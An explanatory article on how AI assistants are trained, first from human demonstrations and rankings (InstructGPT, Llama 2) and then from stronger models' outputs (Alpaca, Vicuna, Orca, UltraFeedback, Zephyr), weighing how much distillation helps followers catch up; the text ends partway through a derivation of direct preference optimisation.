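# Training AI assistants on a stronger model's outputs instead of human data, and how far it helps followers catch up

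## How assistants were first built from human data, and what it means to learn from another model

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model that was trained further after learning to predict text. Developers first did this extra training with material that people wrote and judged. Since 2023, many have instead used the outputs of a stronger model, a practice now usually called distillation. The stronger model is called the teacher, and the model that learns from it is called the student. Distillation matters most to followers, the developers who trail the most capable models (the frontier) and want to close the gap. The catch-up lag is the time a follower takes to match a capability after it appears at the frontier. Much of the debate about distillation is over how much it shortens that lag.

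### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a base model by running a very large body of text through a neural network. They adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it assigns high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word). A base model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably do what a user wants. When researchers at OpenAI asked the base model GPT-3 in French to write a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced a list of further story assignments.

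The standard recipe for turning such a model into an assistant comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example prompts paired with good answers. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, who wrote the answers. The contractors also wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts, because customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3. These counts somewhat overstate the labour, since the team often made several entries from one instruction by swapping the worked examples around it, and the answers to contractor-written prompts averaged only 38 tokens.

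Next came preference data, records of which answers a judge thought better. For each of 33,207 prompts a contractor ranked between four and nine answers that the models had produced. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the set yielded somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. OpenAI used them to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single score $r_\theta(x,y)$. For each pair in which the contractor placed $y_w$ above $y_l$, training lowers

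$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 2 in the right direction gives the contractor's choice a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. The same gap in the wrong direction costs 2.13. After enough pairs the reward model can score answers that no person has read.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. OpenAI ran 31,144 customer prompts through the fine-tuned model, with no human labels at all, and used an algorithm called PPO to raise

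$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\,\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised model it started from. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that starting point. Without it, the model can settle on odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. (Later systems often drop the reward model on tasks with a checkable result and reward the model when, say, its program passes the tests. This is reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, and it needs a check more than it needs a judge.)

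Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to the GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. The comparisons measured how well an answer suited the request, and the training did not give the small model the large one's knowledge. This training took little computing. Ouyang and colleagues put supervised fine-tuning at 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning at 60, against 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. A petaflop/s-day is the computing done in a day by a machine running at 10¹⁵ operations a second.

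### What a follower had to gather

Computing for the assistant stage was therefore a minor obstacle, and base models were becoming easy to get. In February 2023 Meta gave academics the parameters of its LLaMA models (Databricks, 2023). That July it released Llama 2 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download the parameters and run them. Followers still lacked the human work needed to turn a base model into an assistant.

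*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected 27,540 written demonstrations and 1,418,091 human comparisons. The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read an answer from each of two variants of the model, chose the better one and marked how much better it was. Meta kept collecting because a reward model loses accuracy as the assistant improves and the assistant's answers stop resembling those in the old data.

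The imbalance between writing and ranking was deliberate. When the team compared 180 human-written answers with samples from its fine-tuned model, the samples were often as good, so it moved effort from writing answers to ranking them. Touvron and colleagues argue that a model trained on demonstrations copies its weakest annotators as well as its best and cannot do better than the best, whereas people can judge answers they could not have written. The resulting 70-billion-parameter assistant beat ChatGPT on 36% of about 4,000 prompts and tied on 31.5%, but the prompts included no coding or reasoning. The base model solved 29.9% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT at the time.

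In the same work, Meta's helpfulness reward model, trained on more than a million human comparisons, agreed with human choices on 63.2% of Meta's helpfulness test pairs. GPT-4, which anyone could pay to use, agreed on 58.6% with only a plain instruction to pick the better answer and no training on Meta's data. The gap of less than five points looks more important now than it did when the work was published.

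Few followers could spend as much as Meta, and two projects tried to collect human data in the open. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts, replied as the assistant, labelled messages and ranked replies in over 625,000 small tasks. The resulting dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages, of which 8,576 were machine-written, and 461,292 quality ratings. However, only 10,968 conversation trees were completed, and a few very active users supplied a large share of the data.

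Supervised fine-tuning on this material helped. Reinforcement learning gave uneven results. For a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, it raised a chat-quality rating from 979 to 1,068 but lowered the HumanEval score from 0.20 to 0.15. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this was partly because their volunteers had ranked replies written by people, whereas OpenAI's contractors had ranked the model's own. If so, preference data is hard to reuse across models, because the most useful comparisons are between answers from the model being trained. Meta did find, however, that adding outside comparisons to its own did not hurt. Kilcher and colleagues' results also show that a model's conversational style can exceed its ability even when it hasn't copied a stronger model. A 40-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the volunteers' best conversations scored 1,192 on the chat rating, above ChatGPT's 1,110, but only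 0.09 on HumanEval, against ChatGPT's 0.72.

Databricks tried both approaches within weeks. In March 2023, it trained its first Dolly model on the question-and-answer set that Stanford researchers had generated with an OpenAI model for their assistant, Alpaca. Training cost less than $30, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Free Dolly*, a repost of the company's announcement. Customers immediately asked whether they could use the model commercially. They could not, because OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to build a competing model, as Databricks' chief executive told SiliconANGLE (2023). So Databricks ran a contest among its 5,000 employees, which produced 15,000 human-written request-and-response pairs under an open licence, according to Willison (2023). The set was slightly larger than OpenAI's demonstration set and drew on over a hundred times as many people, but it included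 no rankings.

### Distillation in the 2015 sense

The idea of learning from another model is older than chat assistants. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to compress a large, slow model, or the average of several, into a small one that needed less compute to run. The same developer had both the large and small models, so the small one could learn from everything the large one computed.

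Their insight concerned the wrong answers. An image classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a BMW also gives tiny probabilities to "garbage truck" and "carrot", and the first is many times larger than the second. Those ratios carry information about how the model generalises, but at ordinary settings they are too small to affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften them. A classifier computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class $i$ and converts the scores to probabilities by

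$$q_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 0.9975, 0.0025 and 0.00005, and at $T=5$ they become 0.70, 0.21 and 0.09. The student trains on these softened targets, at the same temperature, together with the correct labels where they exist:

$$L=\lambda\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i q_i^{(T)}\log p_i^{(T)}\Big)+(1-\lambda)\big(-\log p_c^{(1)}\big)$$

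Here $q$ is the teacher's distribution, $p$ the student's, $c$ the correct class and $\lambda$ a weight that usually favours the first term. Raising the temperature $T$ scales the adjustments from the soft targets by $1/T^2$, and the $T^2$ factor offsets this.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it also learned from the large one's soft targets, the probabilities the large network gave to each possible digit. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected one setting, the small network's bias against 3s, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" when shown other digits, which it could not have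 done from the large network's top answers alone.

### Learning from text alone

A language model makes the same kind of prediction at every token, so the 2015 method applies directly, with the student trained to match the teacher's probabilities at each position. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, did this for machine translation, then tried a simpler method in which the teacher translated the training sentences and the student was trained on those translations as if people had written them. The survey *KD4MT* (2026) points out that this method needs only source sentences, not human translations.

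The method behind today's assistants is close to that second one. A developer sends prompts to the teacher, collects the answers and trains the student to predict them. Meta did it in-house, sampling many answers from its 70-billion-parameter model, keeping the one with the highest reward score and fine-tuning the smaller Llama 2 assistants on the result. The procedure looks cruder than matching probabilities, but on average it has the same target. Let $q(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the teacher gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ the student's. The student's loss on a sampled answer is $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$. Rewrite this as $-\log q + \log (q/p_\theta)$ and average over the teacher's answers:

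$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=H(q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p_\theta\big)$$

The first term, the entropy, measures how varied the teacher's answers are, and training the student cannot change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student, which is zero only when the two give every answer the same probability. Training on sampled text therefore lowers the divergence in expectation, as matching the teacher's probabilities at $T=1$ would.

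The equation covers only the prompts the developer sends. It assumes the samples are unfiltered. If a developer keeps only the best answers, as Meta did, the student moves towards the filtered set instead. The equation also describes the minimum, which a student with a weaker base model may never reach.

A model's full output probabilities reveal far more per answer than its text does. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its full output at each position is 32,000 probabilities, while the text shows one token. Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 to which the teacher gives one chance in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. A student that saw only sampled labels would need about a million samples to see the first 3 and about a billion to see the first 7.

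A company that sells access to a model through a paid interface normally returns the text but not the probabilities. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the 2015 method therefore cannot be used with such models, and that what people now call distillation is better described as training on synthetic data. The 2015 method still works when the teacher is an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model can see every number it computes.

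How much a student gains from a teacher's text depends on its size relative to the teacher. Gordon and Duh (2019), in *Explaining Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation as Data-Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a small translation model on human translations and on a larger teacher's output. It scored 26.8 with the human translations and 27.7 with the teacher's output on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reference. A student as large as the teacher scored 31.8 with human translations, 30.4 with the teacher's output, and 32.5 with both. These were small models on a narrow task, but a follower trying to match the leader is closer to the position of the second student, for which machine-written text helped as a supplement to human data but not as a replacement.

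A teacher model can do both jobs that OpenAI's contractors did, writing the answers and ranking them. It can also write out a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working before a final answer. The contractors' demonstrations averaged 38 tokens, which left little room for such working.

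## 2023: Alpaca, Vicuna and the limits of copying ChatGPT's answers

### A training set without contractors

The technique that let followers do without most of the human writing began as a way for one model to produce its own training data. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, wanted a large and varied set of instructions, and people who are paid to invent them are expensive and tend to come up with the same familiar tasks. So they had GPT-3 write both the instructions and the answers, and then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the result. The procedure is a loop:

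1. The researchers and their labmates write 175 seed tasks, each an instruction with one worked example. These form the starting pool.
2. A script draws eight instructions from the pool, six human-written and two machine-written, and numbers them under the line "Come up with a series of tasks". GPT-3 continues the list and adds up to seven new instructions.
3. GPT-3 marks each new instruction as a classification task, meaning one with a small fixed set of possible answers, or as something else. The prompt for this step contains 31 examples that people have already sorted.
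4. GPT-3 writes an input for the instruction, if it needs one, and then the answer. For classification tasks it works backwards, listing the possible answers and writing an input to fit each. Without this reversal the inputs lean towards one answer: for a task about spotting grammatical errors, GPT-3 mostly wrote correct sentences.
5. The script discards instructions that mention pictures or graphs, examples that repeat each other, and any instruction that overlaps too much with one already in the pool. Whatever survives joins the pool, and the loop returns to step 2.

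The overlap test uses a measure called ROUGE-L. If two instructions have $m$ and $n$ words, and the longest run of words that appears in both in the same order (gaps allowed) has $\ell$ words, their similarity is

$$\frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

and the script rejects a new instruction at 0.7 or above. "Write a poem about the moon" shares five words in order with "Write a poem about the sea", which gives 10/12, or 0.83, so it goes. "Write a letter to the mayor" shares three, which gives 0.5, so it stays. The test is crude, since "Compose verse on the ocean" would also pass, but it costs nothing to run.

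The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples for about $600. When one of the researchers checked 200 of them, 92% of the instructions made sense, but only 58% of the answers were correct and just 54% of the examples were right in every part. Even so, fine-tuning GPT-3 on this set, for another $338, raised its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100, measured by ROUGE-L overlap with a reference answer. An early InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8.

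GPT-3 generated this data and was then trained on it, so the training had no source of new knowledge. It mostly changed how GPT-3 responded. Before the training, GPT-3 tended to produce irrelevant and repetitive text and did not stop when it should. Nearly half the examples had something wrong with them, but the data was good enough to fix these problems.

Adding data stopped helping much after about 16,000 instructions, but improving the answers helped. The researchers had text-davinci-003, a newer OpenAI model trained with human feedback, rewrite every answer, and the GPT-3 model they trained on the rewritten set did 10% better in human ratings. This side experiment was distillation from a stronger model, which became the main method a few months later.

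### Alpaca and Vicuna

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, March 2023) describes how a Stanford group started from the same 175 seed tasks and used text-davinci-003 to write 52,000 instructions with answers, for less than $500. The group then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them, which took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100. OpenAI's contractors had helped train text-davinci-003, so the group benefited from some of their work through the model's answers, and paid nothing for it beyond the fee for using the model.

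The evaluation was small. Five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which, on prompts about topics such as email, social media and office software. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The judges had helped build Alpaca, and the prompts were easy enough that a fluent answer usually looked like a good one. Taori and colleagues acknowledged these limits, and they thought Alpaca's tendency to invent facts was worse than text-davinci-003's. When asked for the capital of Tanzania, Alpaca answered Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced as capital in 1974.

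Seventeen days later, LMSYS, a group of students and faculty from Berkeley and four other universities, released *Vicuna* (2023). The team trained it on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT, so they did not have to pay for the teacher's answers. Ordinary users had written the prompts, and the conversations had several turns and were much longer than Alpaca's examples. Training the 13-billion-parameter version took a day on eight A100s and cost about $300, and the 7-billion version cost about $140.

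Vicuna became famous for reaching "90% of ChatGPT quality". The team had GPT-4 write 80 questions in eight categories, then showed it two chatbots' answers at a time and asked it to score each out of 10. Vicuna scored 638 points in total, 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

A percentage of this kind is a poor measure of ability because the scale has no meaningful zero. The plain LLaMA base model, which had no assistant training, scored 513 to Vicuna's 694, or 74% of Vicuna's quality by the same arithmetic. Vicuna's own total varied between 638 and 704 depending on its opponent. LMSYS warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and maths, and called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" in a footnote that was repeated less widely than the percentage.

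### What the teacher saved

The saving can be estimated only by assuming how fast people write. Suppose a contractor needs ten minutes to write a prompt and a short answer, and earns $15 an hour, roughly what Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues paid people to compare chatbot answers for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Writing 52,000 examples, as many as Alpaca used, would then take about 8,700 hours and cost $130,000. Forty contractors, the size of OpenAI's team for InstructGPT, would need 27 working days. Alpaca's data cost less than $500, so if collecting it took two days, using a model's answers instead of human writing saved about $129,500 and five weeks.

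This comparison is generous because it assumes 52,000 demonstrations, and OpenAI used only 12,725 prompts. On the same assumptions, writing demonstrations for those prompts would cost $32,000 and take the forty contractors about seven working days. Either sum is large for a university group but small for a company that can train its own base model. The calculation also leaves out the cost of hiring and checking, and of human rankings, which neither Alpaca nor Vicuna used.

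As with InstructGPT, training the base model took nearly all the computing. Meta spent 82,000 GPU-hours training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, according to LMSYS, while Alpaca's fine-tuning took 24. Stanford's $600 covered only the last step, since Meta had already paid to train the base model.

### Style without the knowledge

Alpaca and Vicuna led many people to expect that open models would soon match ChatGPT and that the leading companies would have no lasting advantage. Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley tested this by building their own imitations of ChatGPT.

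They used three base models: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. Their main training set combined about 50,000 cleaned ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public dataset comparing ChatGPT with human experts, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. They trained on subsets ranging from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowd workers then blindly compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts that were not in the training data.

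The crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers were surprised by how good the answers looked. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the trends were the same, but it favored ChatGPT slightly more than the crowd workers did.

On all three standard tests, the imitation models scored no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, no matter how much ChatGPT data they were trained on. The tests were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects; Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia; and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Using a larger base model raised the scores steadily.

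Measuring style separately shows how both results can be true. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the LLaMA base model also gave a list 13% of the time. This rose to 50% after training on 20 million tokens of imitation data and 81% after 150 million. When ChatGPT answered the same prompt again, it gave a list 83% of the time, so the imitation model had nearly matched it on this measure. GPT-4 judged 57% of the base model's answers to have an authoritative tone, compared with 99% of the imitation model's after 20 million tokens.

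In one example from the study, ChatGPT and the imitation were asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. Both gave an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly right and the imitation's was wrong throughout, but a crowd worker would need to know reinforcement learning to notice. The researchers had also removed coding prompts from the human comparison because crowd workers could not check the answers reliably, so the ratings came from the prompts where a weak model could most easily pass for a strong one.

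Training minimizes the student's average loss over the examples. A habit such as opening with a summary sentence recurs in thousands of examples, so learning it lowers the loss a lot. The population of a particular town may come up once, and learning it helps with only one answer. The imitation sets are also small, since LLaMA's base training covered a trillion tokens, several thousand times more than the largest of them.

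Copying answers can even make factual accuracy worse, according to an argument that Gudibande and colleagues borrow from OpenAI's John Schulman. If the teacher correctly names the singer of an obscure song that the student's base model has never seen, training can't connect the name to anything the student knows. It can still teach the student to answer questions about songs by confidently giving a name, and the student will then do this for other songs it has never seen.

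Imitation did work in one case, when the researchers trained models only on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark. The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on that benchmark rose from 20% to 27%, close to ChatGPT's 31%. Training the same model on the broad conversation set instead lowered its accuracy to 15%.

I don't think all of that difference reflects knowledge, because the test expects an answer of a few words. Conversation data trains a model to answer in paragraphs, while 6,000 examples of short answers train it to use the format the test expects. The researchers attribute the falling scores to a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. So the test probably understated what the conversational models knew, and part of the gain from narrow imitation probably came from the student learning to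 state briefly what it already knew.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" lists other reasons for caution. OpenAI may have trained ChatGPT on some of the test questions, which would exaggerate the gap. The experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, without trying the teacher as a judge or a source of rewards, and the largest student had 13 billion parameters. The paper concludes that closing the gap by imitation would take an "unwieldy" amount of data, and that open developers would gain more from building better base models. It also argues, in a point that received less attention, that two groups with equally good base models can cheaply copy each other's assistants.

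### How little it takes to teach the manner

In the same month, a Meta-led team showed that a model could learn the manner of a good assistant from few examples, even without a teacher model. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on exactly 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning or rankings of answers. Most of the examples came from wikiHow and question-and-answer forums such as Stack Exchange, and were filtered for quality. The researchers wrote 200 themselves in a uniform, helpful tone.

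On 300 test prompts, crowd workers judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time and text-davinci-003's 65% of the time. LIMA also beat a 65-billion-parameter Alpaca, which the team had trained on 52 times as many examples. Adding 30 hand-made conversations to LIMA's 1,000 training examples raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, increasing the data as much as 16-fold without making it more varied did not improve the answers.

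Zhou and colleagues used this to propose the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in base training and that the assistant stage teaches it which format to use. Gudibande and colleagues reached the same conclusion from different evidence.

LIMA also reduces the saving estimated above. If 200 carefully written examples and some well-chosen forum posts are enough, and each example takes an hour of a researcher's time at $75, the human route costs $15,000. Zhou and colleagues do say that writing such examples takes considerable mental effort and is hard to scale up. But for conversational style alone, using a teacher model saved a follower a few weeks of skilled work.

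The evidence for LIMA's abilities has the same weakness as Vicuna's, though, because it rests on people preferring its answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this by fine-tuning one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school maths problems. On a test of such problems, the LIMA copy solved 14.7% and the maths copy 46.5%. GPT-4o could have solved most of the problems itself, but when shown both sets of answers and asked which it preferred, it chose the LIMA copy's chattier answers 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24% of the time.

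Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the errors by type. Formatting mistakes had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes kept falling as the training set grew, and accuracy rose as a power of the number of examples. Zhou and colleagues were therefore right about format but wrong about capabilities.

### Where copied data did raise ability

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), released within weeks of *The False Promise*, gave some of the first evidence that imitation could improve more than style. It fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA separately on twelve public datasets, some written by people and some by OpenAI's models, and ran the same tests on each resulting model. ShareGPT conversations raised the MMLU score from 42.3 to 49.3 and accuracy on school maths from 14.5 to 27.0. Alpaca's data lowered the maths score to 9.5. The largest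 maths gain, to 40.0, came from a dataset that included human-written step-by-step solutions.

GPT-4's ratings of the same models' open-ended answers were only loosely related to their maths scores. The ShareGPT model won 70.5% of comparisons against text-davinci-003, the most of the twelve. The model trained on step-by-step solutions was the best at maths but won only 6%. Win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different words in a model's answers, though the researchers note that this doesn't prove word variety caused the ratings. Someone who chose training data by win rate would still have missed the best set for maths.

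The Vicuna team's follow-up paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), has the clearest measurement of how style and knowledge respond to more data. The team trained the 7-billion-parameter model on three amounts of ShareGPT text. Training on 3,000 selected conversations raised GPT-4's rating of the model's chat answers from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, and the full set of 370 million tokens raised it only to 6.00. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam, rose from 35.2 to 37.3 with the 3,000 conversations, to 44.1 with 184 million tokens, and to 47.1 with the full set.

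This conflicts with the results of Gudibande and colleagues, who saw no gain on the same exam with up to 150 million tokens of similar text. The base models were the same and most of the conversations came from the same website, so the difference probably comes from training details that neither group was studying. The table compares the results for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. The last column shows how much of the gap between the base model and ChatGPT the student closed.

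| Training data | Test | Base model | Student | ChatGPT | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT (Vicuna) | Chat answers, rated by GPT-4 | 2.61 | 6.39 | 7.94 | 71% |
| ShareGPT (Vicuna) | MMLU | 47.0 | 52.1 | 70.0 | 22% |
| ShareGPT (Wang, Ivison and colleagues) | School maths | 14.5 | 27.0 | 76.0 | 20% |
| ShareGPT (Wang, Ivison and colleagues) | HumanEval, ten tries per problem | 28.6 | 34.1 | 88.4 | 9% |
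| Broad ChatGPT data (Gudibande and colleagues) | Natural Questions | 20 | 15 | 31 | none |
| Narrow question-and-answer data (Gudibande and colleagues) | Natural Questions | 20 | 27 | 31 | 64% |

Even on the favourable measurements, conversation data closed only about a fifth of the gap in knowledge and maths, and less in coding. The choice of base model mattered more. Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained four base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same mixture of human and OpenAI data, and the average score ranged from 22.2 for the weakest to 38.3 for LLaMA and 45.7 for its successor, Llama 2. On average across their tests, the best of their own models reached 87% of ChatGPT's score and 73% of GPT-4's. They accepted that no existing dataset would bring an open model level with ChatGPT, but thought copied data could help much more if it covered a wide enough range of skills.

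In June 2023, Microsoft researchers introduced Orca, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on explanations from ChatGPT and GPT-4. They sent about five million prompts to ChatGPT, and a million of those to GPT-4 as well, with added instructions such as a request to explain the answer step by step. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored about the same as ChatGPT and more than twice as high as Vicuna, but well below GPT-4.

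An explanation gives the student more to learn from than an answer alone. For example, a question might ask when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:50 and takes 95 minutes. If the training example gives only "16:25", the student has to learn to get from the question to the result in one step. If it shows that an hour later is 15:50 and another 35 minutes makes 16:25, each step is small enough for a weak model to learn. The student can then use the same steps on other trains, because a procedure recurs across examples as a list format does, unlike a single fact such as a town's population.

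Orca's success is limited evidence. Its prompts came from a collection of academic language tasks that looks more like the benchmark than like what users ask, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the type of question. Orca also trained on several million answers, and Gudibande and colleagues had predicted that imitation would need a great deal of data to succeed.

### What has held up since

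Later work supports and refines the finding about style. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 learned a trait, such as concern for animal welfare, from answers rewritten either by GPT-4.1 or by Qwen itself. The student picked up the trait more strongly from GPT-4.1's version, but its score on a set of hard science questions also fell further. This shows that a stronger teacher does not always produce a more capable student. It does not show that every kind of distillation reduces ability, because the student and datasets were small and the aim was to instil a trait.

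The explanation that knowledge "is in the base model" needed more repair. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, point out that nobody had defined what it means for a capability to be there already. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a performance level $\delta$, given a model's parameters $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach that level:

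$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The program's length includes any training examples or adjusted parameters it contains. If the shortest program is tiny, the model already held nearly everything the task needs. The exact minimum can't be computed, so the researchers look for short programs that work and treat their length as an upper limit on the minimum.

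On maths problems, translation and instruction following, they found that programs as small as 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, could bring some models to strong performance. But for models that had only been through base training, reaching the best performance often took megabytes or gigabytes. Once the developers had trained the models as assistants, programs several orders of magnitude shorter could reach the same performance.

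Both sides of the 2023 argument were partly right. Base training gives a model the potential for strong performance, and a small set of examples is enough to bring out some of it. Bringing out the rest can take much more information, which a teacher model's outputs may supply. Gudibande and colleagues were measuring what models learn from conversation logs, which is mainly format.

Later work superseded their more general claim, that imitation closes "little to none" of the gap outside tasks the data covers heavily. The claim assumed that followers would copy the teacher's finished answers. From 2025, followers trained on the teacher's reasoning traces, and the gains in maths and coding were much larger than anything in the table above. Many also stopped relying on copied text to teach reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that, for a 1-billion-parameter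 open model, a minimal set of examples showing only the form of a solution was enough for the supervised stage, and that the reasoning then improved through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

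## Late 2023 and 2024: a stronger model replaces the human judge

Alpaca and Vicuna learned from machine-written answers but had no training stage that used rankings of answers. In late 2023 followers began to get these rankings from a stronger model too. Anthropic had already trained an assistant in 2022 partly on a model's judgements of answers against a list of written principles. By 2023 GPT-4 could judge answers on almost any subject. In *Lecture 7* of a course on training assistants, Lambert argues that machine-made data worked for the ranking stage only once models of GPT-4's class had arrived.

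### Building UltraFeedback

In October 2023, Tsinghua University and several partners released *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), the dataset that made this practical for outsiders. It started with 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, the source of Vicuna's conversations. Others came from academic collections such as TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

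For each prompt, a script drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4, and collected an answer from each. The researchers included several sizes of the same model family so that similar-sounding answers would differ in quality. If all the good answers came from one family, a student could learn to favour that family's phrasing instead of good answers.

GPT-4 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four answers to a prompt at once, along with a description of what each score meant, and gave a reason for every score. In response to a separate request, it wrote a critique of each answer and gave each an overall score out of 10.

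One record begins with a user asking for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements. Cui and colleagues print GPT-4's scores for instruction-following:

| Model that answered | Approximate length | Score | GPT-4's reason, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | 45 words | 3 | Gives a rule of thumb but lacks detail |
| GPT-4 | 100 words | 4 | Nearly complete, could say more about the factors involved |
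| UltraLM-13B | 180 words | 5 | Gives the consensus and mentions individual factors |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 280 words | 5 | Comprehensive, considers various factors |

GPT-4 scored its own answer below that of a 13-billion-parameter model and gave the two longest answers the top score. The Llama 2 answer suggests taking the supplement after time in the sun, which is odd because sunlight makes the body produce vitamin D. This did not lower its score here because accuracy is scored separately, under truthfulness.

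To make training data from such a record, a developer averages the four scores for each answer and pairs a higher-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one. The full set has 255,864 answers and 340,025 pairs, nearly three times the 118,263 human comparisons in Anthropic's public helpfulness data.

### Zephyr and direct preference optimisation

In the same month, a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used this data to build a 7-billion-parameter assistant (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, *Zephyr*, 2023). The team started with Mistral 7B, a strong open-weight base model from the French company Mistral, and trained it in two stages.

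The first was supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, 1.47 million conversations that GPT-3.5 generated. After training on all of it, the model got capital letters wrong and opened answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitals and filtered out the unwanted replies, which left about 200,000 conversations.

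The second stage used UltraFeedback, pairing each prompt's highest-scoring answer with one of the other three, picked at random. For this stage, OpenAI had trained a reward model and then run reinforcement learning against it. Zephyr's developers instead used direct preference optimisation (DPO), published that May by Rafailov and colleagues, which combines the two steps into one.

It rests on a piece of algebra. OpenAI's reinforcement learning raised the reward $r(x,y)$ while penalising drift from the fine-tuned model $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$, with a weight $\beta$ on the penalty. For any given reward, the model that strikes the best balance is known exactly:

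$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives
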